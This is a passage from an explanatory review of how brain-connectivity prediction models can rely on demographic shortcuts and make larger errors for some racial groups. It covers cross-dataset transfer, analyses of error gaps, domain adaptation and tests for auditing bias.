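| Executive function | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Between datasets, the correlations were 0.13 to 0.35 for language and 0.14 to 0.28 for executive function. Models trained on the other two datasets did best when tested on the PNC. The team also trained models on one individual test and used them to predict a different test in another dataset. These predictions were significant for 58 of 72 pairs of language tests and 61 of 94 pairs of executive function tests, with median correlations of 0.14 and 0.11.

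Models trained on HBN or HCP-Development did better on the PNC than in cross-validation on their own datasets. Adkinson and colleagues suggest that training on diverse data may improve prediction. Two other explanations are at least as plausible. Scores there may be easier to predict, since every participant was scanned on the same machine and models trained on the PNC were also the most accurate. Or a demographic link may be stronger in the PNC, which can make a shortcut more accurate in a new dataset than in the one it came from.

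### Did the differences between the samples break the demographic links?

The three samples differ in their proportions of racial and ethnic minority participants, but this has only a modest effect on the correlation between race and achievement. That correlation is about 0.40 in the PNC, which has similar numbers of Black and White participants. If only 15% of participants were Black and the difference in average scores stayed the same, it would still be 0.30.

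The link would disappear only if racial groups had the same average score, and nothing about these samples suggests that they do. All three samples come from the United States. Greene and colleagues note that African American and Hispanic or Latino participants there tend to score lower than white participants on neuropsychological tests, for complex reasons that include quality of education and neighbourhood disadvantage. For race, the transfer test therefore probably resembles the first row of the invented table, in which a shortcut and a signal do equally well.

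The size of the correlations is somewhat better evidence against a pure race shortcut. When Orlichenko and colleagues moved a race classifier from BSNIP to the PNC, the two groups' average scores were about one standard deviation apart, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 with race. If language scores in the PNC correlate with race at 0.40, as achievement did, a model that detected only race, and did so equally well, would predict language with a correlation of only 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18. To reach the best result, 0.35, it would have to identify race correctly about 96% of the time in a dataset it had not been trained on. Race alone is unlikely to explain that result, but a combination of race, family circumstances and other characteristics might.

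Adkinson and colleagues also report that accuracy within each dataset was similar when they controlled for age, sex, minority status, socioeconomic status, head motion and clinical symptoms. This control was weak. According to their methods, they applied it during feature selection, by choosing connections that correlated with the score after adjustment for the confound. Those connections could still contain information about the confound, which the ridge model could use to predict the unadjusted score. Adjusting the scores too, or testing within groups in the second dataset, would be more convincing.

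The link between age and test scores probably does differ between the samples. Scores in HCP-Development and the HBN were already corrected or scaled for age, while most of those in the PNC apparently were not. A model trained on the PNC could therefore use brain development to predict scores there, but this would not help it in the other two datasets. PNC models of executive function did lose accuracy elsewhere. A later paper, *Feature selection leads to divergent neurobiological interpretations of brain-based machine learning biomarkers* (Adkinson, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026), reports a correlation of 0.33 within the PNC and 0.14 in HCP-Development for models that used the most predictive tenth of the connections.

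That drop is weak evidence that the PNC model relied on an age shortcut, because a model trained on HCP-Development itself also reached only 0.14. Either the scores in that dataset are hard to predict or the scans contain less information. Outside models also tended to be more accurate on the tests that the dataset's own model predicted well, with a correlation of 0.72 between the two accuracies. A transferred model should therefore be compared with a model trained on the new dataset, as well as with its own earlier accuracy.

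### Models with no connections in common can all transfer

In their 2026 paper, Adkinson and colleagues give a more basic reason not to treat transfer as proof of what a model has learned. They ranked all the connections by how strongly they correlated with the target in the training data, divided them into ten equal, non-overlapping sets and trained a separate model on each. The models were trained on one of the three developmental datasets and used to predict language or executive function in another, which gave 12 combinations. Sets below the top one transferred successfully in all 12. For models of executive function trained on PNC and tested on HCP-Development, the correlation was 0.14 for the top set and 0.13 for the ninth.

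These models emphasised different brain networks. In the PNC, the network map for the top set explained only 0.5% of the variance in the map for the third set. A researcher who tested only the top set might have thought its success in a second dataset confirmed that executive function depends on those networks.

Any signal spread widely across the brain could produce this result. Cognitive ability might be such a signal, but age and sex are too, and the team could also predict both from the lower-ranked sets. Those sets still gave significant predictions when the team controlled for age, sex, minority status, socioeconomic status and head motion. Adkinson and colleagues nevertheless warn that models may capture confounds, and that lower-ranked connections may be more susceptible to this.

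### Measuring how far the new participants are from the old ones

A test on a different dataset is hard to interpret unless researchers measure how different it is. In *Population heterogeneity in clinical cohorts affects the predictive accuracy of brain imaging*, Benkarim, Paquola and colleagues (2022) measured differences between participants using propensity scores based on characteristics such as age, sex and site. They predicted diagnoses for 297 people from ABIDE and 551 from HBN, and varied how far the test participants' scores lay from those of the training participants. Accuracy depended strongly on these differences, and the usual corrections for confounds did not remove the dependence.

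The distance between two datasets doesn't alone show whether a shortcut has failed. A test sample can be much older than the training sample but have the same link between sex and diagnosis, or it can closely match the training sample in every average but have no such link. Accuracy may also fall with distance because the brain pattern related to a diagnosis changes with age. Researchers therefore need to report the link between each group and the target in both datasets, along with the distance.

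The most useful new samples would be ones where demographic characteristics correlate differently. Brendan Adkinson, first author of both transfer papers, says in Neuroscience News' *Building Better Brain Imaging Models for Broader Clinical Use* that he is looking at how to make models work for rural populations, because large studies recruit mainly around cities. If race, income and schooling are related differently in rural areas, a rural sample could lack correlations found in both New York and Philadelphia.

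### Why a model without a shortcut can fail

A different age range can ruin a model's predictions even if it detects a real signal. Ju, Collas and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking External Generalization of SPD Matrix Learning for Resting-State fMRI Connectome Prediction*, predicted age from connectivity in six datasets, each time training on five and testing on the sixth. The table gives the best result on each measure among six versions of their models:

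| Dataset left out | Average error (years) | R² | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABIDE (mostly children and young adults) | 33.9 | −20.30 | 0.26 |
| COBRE (schizophrenia and controls) | 15.2 | −1.21 | 0.33 |
| Cam-CAN (healthy adults of all ages) | 11.4 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| ADNI (ageing and dementia) | 8.9 | −1.28 | 0.29 |
| OASIS-3 (ageing and dementia) | 6.3 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| ADNIDOD (older adults) | 5.7 | −1.08 | 0.08 |

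The model must have guessed too high for nearly everyone in ABIDE, because participants there averaged 17 years old and most people in the other datasets were much older. A constant error of 34 years would account for about 93% of the squared error. Despite this large error, the model still ranked participants by age slightly better than chance. It had its smallest average error on ADNIDOD but almost no ability to rank people by age there, because everyone was of a similar age.

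Ju and colleagues got much better results when they pooled all six datasets and used ordinary cross-validation than when they left out a whole dataset for testing. In the pooled data, a model could predict age partly by recognising the dataset, since a scan that looks like ABIDE probably belongs to a young person. Testing on a left-out dataset removes that shortcut but also introduces new ages, diagnoses and scanners, so the drop in accuracy doesn't measure how much the shortcut contributed.

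Scanner differences can do more than shift everyone's features by the same amount. Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, studied eight methods of converting structural brain scans into numerical features, most of them neural networks, in 17 datasets. Within a dataset, simple classifiers could recognise the type of MRI image from the features produced by any of the eight methods. With most methods, the classifiers failed on a dataset they had not been trained on.

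The reason was that the same difference between images pointed in a different direction in each dataset's features. Suppose that men score one point higher than women on feature 1 in the first dataset, and one point higher on feature 2 in the second, with no other differences. A sex classifier trained on the first dataset uses only feature 1, so it does no better than chance on the second. Subtracting each dataset's average wouldn't help, because the sexes would still differ only on feature 2 in the second dataset. Luu and Tuchinov found that four methods of removing information about the source dataset also failed to improve transfer between image types.

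They studied anatomy, but Fan and colleagues found a related problem with connectivity in ABIDE, where classifiers transferred worse between sites whose main patterns of variation overlapped less. A model that relies entirely on race or sex can fail in the same way, because it may be unable to identify the group in a new dataset even if the link between group and target still holds there. Avci and colleagues, for example, could identify sex and race from image contrast within most datasets but usually not between them.

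Using a different test of the same ability also lowers accuracy. If a model's predictions correlate at 0.40 with scores on one vocabulary test, and those scores correlate at 0.60 with scores on a second, the predictions should correlate at about 0.24 with the second test, assuming the model detects only what the tests share. Accuracy also falls when scores vary less in the new sample. If their standard deviation is a third smaller, a correlation of 0.40 falls to about 0.28, even if the predictions rise with the scores at the same rate and scatter around that trend by the same amount.

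Finally, a classifier's threshold can be wrong for the new dataset, as may have happened to the race classifiers transferred between the PNC and BSNIP. The AUC for classifiers, or a correlation for continuous scores, can show whether a model still ranks people correctly. But a good ranking doesn't rule out a shortcut, because a model that recognises groups will also rank people correctly wherever the groups differ in the same direction as in the training data.

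### What each pattern of results supports

The interpretation depends on the link between group and target in the new dataset, so researchers have to measure that link before they can use this table.

| Result in the new dataset | Link between group and target there | What it supports | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy holds up | Same as in training | The model detects something common to both datasets | A signal or a shortcut |
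| Accuracy holds up | Absent or reversed | The model does not depend mainly on that group | A shortcut based on another characteristic |
| Accuracy is higher than in training | Stronger | Very little | Better measurements, or a shortcut that works better |
| Accuracy falls | Same as in training | Something other than the link has changed | Scanner, age range, a different test or a shifted threshold, with or without a shortcut |
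| Accuracy falls to chance | Absent | A shortcut is likely if a model trained on the new dataset does well within each group | Any of the same technical changes |
| Accuracy is well below chance | Reversed | Strong evidence of a shortcut | Opposite brain–behaviour mappings in the two datasets |
| R² is negative but people are ranked correctly | Any | The predictions are too high, too low or too spread out | A signal or a shortcut |
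| The same kinds of people are misclassified in both datasets | Same as in training | The two datasets' models are similar | A shared shortcut, or noise in the test scores |

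## Do these models make larger errors for some racial groups?

In the large American datasets, models trained on connectivity usually make larger errors when predicting scores for Black participants than for White participants. But the gap depends on which score is being predicted, and it sometimes reverses. Part of it comes from the scores themselves, because a model will tend to make larger errors for a group whose scores are more spread out, even if it uses no brain data.

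### Errors for Black and White participants with similar scores

Li and colleagues trained models on everyone in a dataset, as most teams do, and then compared the errors for Black and White participants with similar scores. They used 948 HCP adults (721 White, 129 Black) and 5,351 ABCD children (2,999 White, 635 Black). Their main method, kernel ridge regression, bases each prediction mostly on the scores of people with similar connectivity.

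For the test, they selected White participants who matched the Black participants on score, age, sex and head motion. The HCP had too few Black participants to also match on education, income and brain size, and the team excluded 28 of the 129 because they were hard to match. Those 28 included more women and more people with little schooling or low incomes, so the results may not hold for Black participants in general. In ABCD, the team matched children within each site and also matched on brain size and parents' education, which produced 192 to 301 pairs, depending on the measure.

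They calculated R² separately for each group, as

R² = 1 − (mean squared error in the group) / V

where V is the variance of the scores among Black and White training participants together. Because V is the same for both groups, the group with the lower R² is always the one with the larger squared error.

In the HCP, error was significantly larger for Black participants on 42 of 51 measures and for White participants on none. In ABCD, it was larger for Black children on 20 of 36 measures and for White children on five, including visual memory and anxious or depressed feelings. The results were similar with ordinary ridge regression, where error was larger for Black participants on 44 measures in the HCP and 23 in ABCD, and without confound regression, where the counts were 45 and 20.

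These counts need care because the models could not predict most of the measures. Only six HCP measures met the team's standard for predictability, and five of those had larger errors for Black participants (spatial orientation, grip strength, reading aloud, cognitive flexibility and openness). Of the ten predictable measures in ABCD, four had larger errors for Black children (vocabulary, crystallised cognition, working memory and executive function) and one, matrix reasoning, had larger errors for White children, though that gap reversed when the team switched to ordinary ridge regression. On the other measures, a gap can hardly mean that a useful brain-behaviour relationship failed to carry over to Black participants, because the model had not learned one. The 42 results are also far from independent, since all of them rely on the same 101 Black participants.

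The direction of the errors is better evidence about shortcuts than their size. In ABCD, the models tended to underpredict cognitive scores and overpredict scores for aggression, rule-breaking and social problems more for Black children than for matched White children. A model that ignored the brain data would make about the same predictions for both matched groups, so the difference in predictions must come from some difference in connectivity. A model that used race as a shortcut would produce this pattern, as would one that detected children's usual ability, if the Black children had a lower average and some were matched because they had scored above their usual level. Whatever the cause, Li and colleagues warn that a diagnostic system with such errors could produce more false positives for Black children.

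### Training on Black children only

An obvious explanation for the gap is that most of the training participants were White. To test it, the team trained new models in ABCD on Black children only, on the same number of White children, or on equal numbers of both. (The HCP had too few Black participants for this.) The table gives the number of measures, out of 36, on which each group had significantly larger errors:

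| Training children | Larger error for Black children | Larger error for White children | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White only | 25 | 1 | 10 |
| Equal numbers | 22 | 5 | 9 |
| Black only | 18 | 8 | 10 |

So the make-up of the training sample matters, but it can't fully explain the gap. For vocabulary and overall cognition, models trained on White children showed a gap, while models trained on Black children showed no significant gap. For reading, working memory and crystallised cognition, the gap remained even when every training child was Black.

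Li and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining gap may arise before any model is trained. The standard brain templates used to align scans and the atlas that defined the 400 cortical regions are both based mostly on people of European descent. The behavioural tests may also measure the intended ability less well in some groups. The team did not test either explanation.

The researchers examined whether the models had learned brain patterns that suited one group better. Kernel ridge regression doesn't give each connection a directly interpretable weight, so they calculated how strongly each connection varied with the model's *predicted* scores among the training participants. They compared this pattern with how strongly each connection varied with the *actual* scores, separately for Black and White test participants. Models trained on the full datasets tended to be more accurate for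 the group whose actual pattern was closer to the learned one, though the relationship was weak in both datasets.

That relationship is partly automatic. If a model's predictions rise with the actual scores in a group, the connections it uses must, on balance, vary with the scores in that group too. The comparison therefore restates the difference in accuracy more than it explains it.

The models trained on one group at a time also learned different patterns. For two tests of delayed recall, those trained on Black children associated better memory with weaker connectivity between a visual and a limbic network, while those trained on White children associated it with stronger connectivity. The groups could really differ in how connectivity relates to memory. But each model was trained on only a few hundred children, and patterns estimated from so few people vary considerably by chance. Training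 two models on separate samples of White children would show how much the patterns differ by chance alone.

### Why R² and correlation can disagree

When Li and colleagues measured accuracy by correlation instead of R², accuracy was still higher for White participants on most of the predictable measures, but the difference reversed for some. In the HCP, for example, predictions of grip strength had a higher R² for White participants but a higher correlation for Black participants. The two metrics led to inconsistent conclusions for 13 measures in the HCP and five in ABCD.

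The reason is that correlation ignores two things that add to squared error. If the actual scores in a group have mean m and standard deviation s, the predictions have mean m̂ and standard deviation ŝ, and the two correlate at r, then

mean squared error = (m̂ − m)² + s² + ŝ² − 2rsŝ

The first term is the offset, the amount by which predictions are too high or too low on average. The second is the spread of the actual scores. An invented example shows how much each can matter. Suppose that V is 100 and the predictions have a standard deviation of 4 in every case:

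| Group | Standard deviation of scores | Offset | Correlation | Squared error | R² using V | R² using the group's own variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10 | 0 | 0.40 | 84 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Black, offset only | 10 | 3 | 0.40 | 93 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Black, wider spread only | 12 | 0 | 0.40 | 122 | −0.22 | 0.16 |
| Black, both | 12 | 3 | 0.45 | 126 | −0.26 | 0.13 |

In the last row, the model ranks Black participants more accurately than White participants, but its R² for Black participants is much lower. Most of that difference comes from the group's wider spread, and it nearly disappears if R² uses the variance within each group. Li and colleagues chose a shared V because they did not want to assume that each group has its own variance. This is reasonable for comparing errors in points, but it makes R² a poor measure of how much the model has learned about each group.

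Both causes occurred in their data. Despite the matching, the two groups' scores had significantly different variances on 13 HCP measures, mostly measures of emotion and social life. In ABCD, the variances differed slightly but not significantly. Six of the 13 HCP measures on which the metrics disagreed had a larger offset for Black participants. One of the six was grip strength, which the model underpredicted.

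### More variable scores among Black children

Differences in spread are much more common in ABCD without matching. *Racialized Heteroscedasticity in Neuroimaging Features, Behavior Measures, and Neuroimaging-Based Predictive Models* (Fields, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) compared the variance of the same 36 measures in 2,094 Black and 6,913 White children. After correction for multiple tests, scores varied more among Black children on 27 measures and more among White children on three. The team calls this unequal variance, or heteroscedasticity, "racialized" because they think it reflects unequal social conditions.

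For rule-breaking, the standard deviations were 2.34 and 1.65, so the variance among Black children was twice as large. Connectivity predicted rule-breaking with a correlation of only 0.12, which corresponds to little more than 1% of the variance, so almost all the variance remains as error. A model this weak will almost certainly have about twice the squared error for Black children, and so will a null model that predicts each group's mean.

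Unequal spread can't explain every gap. The standard deviations for picture vocabulary were almost identical, at 7.60 and 7.57, yet Li and colleagues found larger errors for Black children on that measure. Their matched sample was a subset of ABCD, so its spread could have been different, but an offset or a poorer fit seems a more likely explanation for the vocabulary gap.

Fields and colleagues then predicted the measures from resting connectivity in 4,736 children, 844 of them Black, using the method that adds up the connections most strongly related to the score. Twenty measures were at least modestly predictable. The models' predictions had larger squared error for Black children on 18 of these, but they also correlated more strongly with actual scores for Black children on 15.

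The team used a simulation to show that variance alone could do this. They created two groups in which a single brain feature had the same relationship with a score, then increased the variance of the feature, the score or both in the second group. In one version, the second group had twice the feature variance and 1.5 times the score variance. Calculating from their settings gives a correlation of 0.29 in the first group and 0.33 in the second, while squared error rises from 2.75 to 4.0 without any shortcut.

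This version requires the variance of the brain feature to differ by more than the variance of the score, and the evidence for that is weak. Among the 35,778 resting connections, 16% had significantly different variances in the two groups, compared with about 5% expected by chance, and 62% of those varied more among Black children. Correcting for multiple tests cut the number from 5,727 to 875. When the team also adjusted for age, sex, income and head motion, corrected for site and used equal numbers of Black and White children, only two connections still differed significantly. Equalizing the groups meant discarding most of the White children, so some differences may have disappeared only because the test became less sensitive.

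The models' predictions were also more spread out for Black children on 16 of the 20 measures, which the team treats as a sign that the models are less stable for them. A binomial test gave p = 0.012 for a split of at least 16 to 4, but it assumes that the 20 measures are independent. These measures came from the same children, and some were composites of others. Only two differences, for rule-breaking and a parent's rating of manic symptoms, were significant after correction for multiple tests. With equal numbers of Black and White children, one remained significant after correction. After also adjusting for site and the other confounds, two reached p < 0.05 without correction, compared with about one expected by chance. The evidence that the predictions were more spread out for Black children is therefore weak, although the greater spread of their behavioural scores is well supported.

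If a group's actual scores vary more, an accurate model should give that group more varied predictions, so a wider spread of predictions is not in itself a fault.

### Which kinds of brain scan have the largest gaps?

The gap in error between racial groups may be smaller for connectivity than for other brain measures. In *When Brain Models Aren't Universal* (2025), a University of Otago team led by Farzane Lal Khakpoor used each of 81 kinds of MRI measure in ABCD to predict cognitive functioning under four training strategies. Models trained on one racial group worked best for that group. Models trained on children sampled without regard to race worked better for White children, who were the majority.

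Training on equal numbers of Black and White children reduced the gap without lowering accuracy, and adding more Black children beyond that point brought diminishing returns. Measures that predicted cognition more strongly also tended to have smaller gaps. Combining several kinds of scan improved accuracy but did not make the models fairer. The gap was smaller for brain activity during tasks and largest for structural scans, where it remained significant even with balanced training.

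The Otago team's result looks more encouraging than Li and colleagues' finding that training only on Black children left a gap on 18 of 36 measures. Much of the difference probably comes from what each study predicted. The Otago team predicted general cognitive functioning, and Li and colleagues also found no significant gap in overall cognition after that training.

### Adapting a model with 10 to 100 Black children

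Balanced training requires a reasonable number of Black participants, but many studies have only a few dozen. *Supervised Domain Adaptation Mitigates Cross-Ethnicity Prediction Error in Neuroimaging-Based Cognitive Prediction* (Lal Khakpoor, van der Vliet and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such small numbers could still help. Domain adaptation means adjusting a model trained on one population so that it works better on another. The models predicted participants' total score on seven cognitive tests, with a separate model for each of 80 MRI measures, nine of them based on connectivity.

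The researchers first trained each model on White children only. They then brought in between 10 and 100 Black children, either by simply adding them to the training data or through one of four adaptation methods, and tested the model on other Black children. Balanced weighting, the simplest of the four methods, gives the added children far more influence than their number alone would. The researchers set its ratio to 0.8, which in the usual version of the method gives the Black children 80% of the total weight, whether there are 10 or 100.

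Before adaptation, the gap was largest for structural scans and for diffusion scans, which trace the brain's wiring, and smallest for connectivity. Adaptation helped most where the gap was largest (the correlation between gap and gain was 0.79). Balanced weighting did slightly better than the other methods and worked with as few as ten Black children. The abstract says that all the methods reduced error for Black participants and calls the improvement for connectivity limited, but even this overstates the connectivity gain, which was close to zero and sometimes negative.

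eLife's reviewers raised several objections, and the most serious is that the study doesn't establish that the gap shrank. It reports errors for Black children after adaptation, but not for White children. One reviewer also doubts that ten children could teach a model a stable relationship between brain and cognition, and suggests that they merely shifted its predictions up or down.

A calculation supports that suspicion. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 in each group and the Black average is 0.8 lower than the White average, slightly less than the difference in achievement scores in the PNC. A model that uses no brain data and predicts the White average for everyone has an average absolute error of 0.80 for White children and 1.04 for Black children. If ten Black children together get 80% of the weight in training, the single predicted value moves most of the way to the Black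 average. The error falls to about 0.83 for Black children and rises to about 0.98 for White children. Adding the same ten children to thousands of White children without extra weight would barely change either error.

Even a null model would appear to benefit greatly from balanced weighting, and the gap would reverse rather than close. The reviewer estimates from the study's graphs that ten children lowered the error by 0.10 to 0.25 standard deviations for some structural measures. The hypothetical null model improves by 0.21.

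Another reviewer objects that the comparison was too easy because it didn't include a model trained on equal numbers of Black and White children, although Li and colleagues had already reduced the gap with balanced samples. The Otago team omitted such a model because they were studying situations in which balancing is impractical. But a team with 100 Black participants could train a model on 100 people from each group, or on the 100 Black participants alone, and test whether adaptation does better.

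The reviewers also point out that absolute error, like squared error, is larger in a group with more varied scores. They add that the correlation between gap and gain is partly inevitable, since the largest gaps leave the most room for improvement. Black children were unevenly distributed across the ABCD sites, so an adapted model could have learned to recognise scanners. One reviewer criticises the study for treating race as a sampling problem while ignoring the social conditions that shape brain development and test scores.

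That last objection may help explain why connectivity had such a small gap. A model trained only on White children can't learn to detect race, but it can learn brain patterns that go with poverty, which would lower its predictions for Black children living in similar conditions. Its average prediction for Black children would then be closer to their actual average, and its errors would be smaller. This explanation is speculative. In Marek's study, cortical thickness predicted neighbourhood conditions almost as well as connectivity did, so structural models should have been able to do the same. The number of usable scans also ranged from about 4,000 to more than 11,000 depending on the measure, which makes the ranking of scan types less certain.

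### Why the studies give different answers

The studies disagree partly because they matched participants differently. Li and colleagues compared Black and White participants with similar scores. The Otago team's 2026 study matched two halves of ABCD to each other, using one for training and the other for testing, so Black and White children within each half could still differ in their average scores. If they did, a model trained on White children would make larger errors for Black children simply by predicting the White average. In Li and colleagues' design, predicting the same value for everyone would produce almost no gap in error unless the matched groups differed in the spread of their scores.

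Comparing groups without matching estimates how large the model's errors would be for children like those in the sample. Comparing matched participants instead tests whether two people with the same score get equally accurate predictions, but it excludes anyone without a match.

The choice of metric matters at least as much. Fields and colleagues found opposite patterns for squared error and correlation in the same models, so reporting only one would be misleading. Greene and colleagues counted misclassifications and found that which group was misclassified more often depended on whether people had high or low scores.

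Whether a model makes larger errors for some groups also depends on what it predicts. Wang, Chaudhari and Davatzikos (2023), in *Bias in machine learning models can be significantly mitigated by careful training*, used brain MRI from many studies to diagnose Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia and autism, and concluded that well-trained models generalise well and are not necessarily biased. This is compatible with the results for test scores and behaviour, because a diagnosis has no spread of scores that could differ between groups. A disease such as Alzheimer's also produces far larger brain differences than those between people whose vocabulary scores are a few points apart.

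### A gap without a shortcut, and a shortcut without a gap

A performance gap does not prove that a model uses a shortcut, and equal errors don't rule one out, as the ABCD figures show.

A model can make larger errors for one racial group without using a demographic shortcut. Suppose a model predicts the same rule-breaking score for every child, and so uses no information about any of them. If Black and White children have the same average score and the model predicts that average, its typical error in each group is that group's standard deviation, which is 2.34 points for Black children and 1.65 for White children.

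For picture vocabulary, the standard deviations of the two groups are nearly equal. If the group averages differed by 8 points, a model could detect race perfectly from connectivity and predict each group's average. It would rely only on the shortcut, yet its typical error would be 7.6 points in both groups.

If researchers removed the shortcut and nothing else in the brain data was useful, the model would predict the overall average for every child. In a sample that was one-fifth Black, that average would be 1.6 points from the White average and 6.4 points from the Black average. Removing the shortcut would therefore create a gap between the groups, because the typical error would rise only slightly for White children, to 7.7, but to 9.9 for Black children.

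Comparing Black and White children with the same vocabulary score would reveal the shortcut, because the model would always predict a score 8 points lower for the Black child. If their shared score were midway between the two group averages, the model would underestimate the Black child's score and overestimate the White child's by the same amount, 4 points.

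## What should a bias audit of such a model test?

Shortcuts and performance gaps can each occur without the other, so an audit needs several tests. The table lists seven, starting with a check of the training data and ending with a test on a second dataset. An auditor would repeat them for each group variable of concern, such as race or sex.

| Question | Calculation | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
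| Does the target differ between groups in the training data? | The difference between group averages, and the correlation between group and target | Whether the model takes advantage of the difference |
| How well do demographics alone predict the target? | R² of a model given only the labels, then of one given the labels and connectivity | Whether any gain from adding connectivity comes from the target or from something unlisted, such as income |
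| Do the features reveal the group? | Balanced accuracy or AUC of a classifier trained to identify the group | Whether the model uses that information |
| Does the model work within each group? | R² and correlation in each group, with training samples of equal size | Whether it uses a different shortcut inside the group |
| Do the predictions track the group more closely than the target? | The correlation of the predictions with each | Whether a real mechanism that differs between the groups is responsible |
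| Do the errors differ between groups? | RMSE, offset (the average error) and the slope of actual on predicted scores, by group | Whether a gap comes from a shortcut, noisier scans or more variable scores |
| Does the model still work where the link between group and target is different? | Accuracy in a second dataset, or a selected part of it, where the link is absent or reversed | Why accuracy falls, if scanners, ages or tests also differ |

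### What a pure race shortcut would look like

The tests of predictions and errors can give surprising results. For example, suppose two models of school achievement in the PNC each explain about 8% of the variance, so their predictions correlate with the scores at 0.28. One model detects only race, while the other detects something related to achievement, and its predictions don't depend on race among people with the same score. Race correlates with the score at 0.40, as in the PNC, and the average scores of White and Black participants differ by 13 points.

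The correlations multiply, as in the earlier calculations, so the shortcut model's predictions must correlate with race at 0.28/0.40 = 0.70. The achievement model's predictions are related to race only through the score, so they correlate with race at just 0.28 × 0.40 = 0.11. The other figures in this table follow from the PNC averages and standard deviations, for models whose predictions are correct on average and not too spread out across the whole sample:

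| | Model that detects only race | Model that detects only achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predictions and race | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Average overprediction for Black participants | 3.6 points | 6.5 points |
| Average underprediction for White participants | 3.1 points | 5.5 points |
| Difference in predictions between White and Black participants with the same score | 6.4 points | 0 |
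| Rise in actual score per point of predicted score, within either group | 0 | 0.85 |

The shortcut model has smaller offsets, so it would look better in an audit that reported only the average error in each group. The achievement model has larger offsets because it is weak and predicts close to the overall average for everyone, which is too high for the group with the lower average and too low for the other.

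The within-group slope separates the two models better. When the shortcut model predicts a higher score for one Black participant than for another, it does so only because the first participant's scan is more typical of White participants, which doesn't indicate who actually scored higher. The correlation between predictions and race also separates the models clearly, and calculating it requires no new scans or training. A noisy achievement test would slightly reduce the contrast. If 80% of the variance in scores reflected people's usual ability and the second model detected that ability, its predictions would correlate with race at about 0.14.

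A weak model can't do well on every row. Parikh and colleagues derive the equivalent result for classifiers from known theorems. When an outcome is more common in one group, a classifier's risk scores generally can't both mean the same thing in each group and have the same distribution among people with the same outcome. An auditor therefore has to decide in advance which property matters more for the intended use. To measure offset, Parikh and colleagues subtract the average prediction from the average outcome in each group and compare the two results. Unlike the more common expected calibration error, this measure is not biased when one group is much smaller.

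### Why encoding does not prove use

Many audits stop after showing that a model's features reveal race or sex. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether features encode a patient characteristic and whether a classifier uses it, in 230,697 chest X-rays from one Boston hospital. They trained logistic regressions on features from six large pretrained networks to detect ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. For each of 24 patient characteristics, they then subtracted from the features whatever a linear model could predict from that characteristic, retrained the logistic regressions, and recorded how far the AUC fell.

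| Characteristic | AUC for detecting it from the features | Average fall in AUC after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest characteristic to detect but made almost no difference to the diagnoses. The strength of the association between a characteristic and the finding in the hospital's own data mattered more, accounting for half of the variation in the AUC drops.

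Performance gaps between racial groups were also distinct from dependence on race. The AUC differed between groups by 0.069 on average, at least 30 times as much as it fell when race was removed. One of the two networks that depended most on race had the smallest gap.

Encoded race may still be harmful in connectivity models despite these results. Kim and colleagues found that a model is more likely to use a characteristic when it is strongly linked to the target. Race is strongly linked to the target in the PNC, where the odds of an above-median achievement score are about four times as high for White participants as for Black participants.

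Their method also removes only linear information, so a small neural network could still identify sex from the corrected features with an AUC of 0.97, and race with 0.91. When they removed five of the characteristics with a non-linear method, the order of importance stayed the same, with sex and race at the bottom. But *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* gives a reason for caution, because networks that showed clear signs of using demographic shortcuts performed the same after the linear direction that encoded the group was removed from their features.

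### Changing the balance of the training data

An audit can test more directly whether a model uses demographic information by changing the link between demographic group and target in the training data and checking whether the model's behaviour changes too. Achara and colleagues did this in their Alzheimer's experiment, training two kinds of neural network on structural scans from ADNI.

They first checked that classifiers could identify participants' sex and race from the scans in ADNI, OASIS-3 and the HCP. They scored the classifiers with F1, which combines the share of a group that the classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. A perfect classifier scores 1. F1 was about 0.9 for both sexes in every dataset. For Black participants it ranged from 0.77 to 0.93, but the ADNI test set included only 17 Black people.

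They then trained each network to detect Alzheimer's disease, using a baseline set and skewed sets. In the skewed sets, the link between group and diagnosis ran in the opposite direction from the test set, but the proportion of patients stayed the same. They made two skewed sets for sex but only one for race, because there were too few Black participants for a second.

Performance dropped more for sex than for race, and the networks' ability to recognise patients fell more than their ability to recognise healthy people. Accuracy generally rose for the combinations of group and diagnosis that were common in training and fell for the rare ones. A shortcut would produce this pattern, but so would a lack of examples, if a network had seen too few Black patients to learn what the disease looks like in them. Achara and colleagues accept that they need more Black participants to distinguish between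 these explanations.

For their second line of evidence, they compared which brain regions the networks relied on. They ranked the regions by importance for the skewed network, the baseline network and a network trained to identify the group, then subtracted the baseline ranks from the other two sets. With one of the architectures, the two sets of differences correlated at 0.85 and 0.59 in the sex experiments and 0.32 in the race experiment.

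These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because subtracting the same ranking from two others makes the differences correlate at about 0.5 even when all three rankings are unrelated. Achara and colleagues ran a permutation test to account for this, and only one of the three correlations, 0.85, remained significant.

The follow-up, *Localising Shortcut Learning*, used a partial correlation instead, which does not have this problem, and found 0.89 for sex in ADNI. It also gives the number of people in each training set:

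| Training set | Healthy women | Healthy men | Women with Alzheimer's | Men with Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly balanced | 86 | 88 | 57 | 72 |
| Skewed | 174 | 4 | 2 | 140 |

In the skewed training set, 98% of people were healthy women or ill men. The researchers tested both networks on people with equal proportions of each sex within each diagnosis, and judged each network by its accuracy on the combination of sex and diagnosis where it did worst. The skewed network did worse than the balanced one, and adding more healthy men and ill women to the training data generally helped. Yet its features revealed sex only slightly better than the balanced network's, with an AUC of 0.79 compared with 0.76, so an audit that measured only how well the features encode sex would have found little difference between the two.

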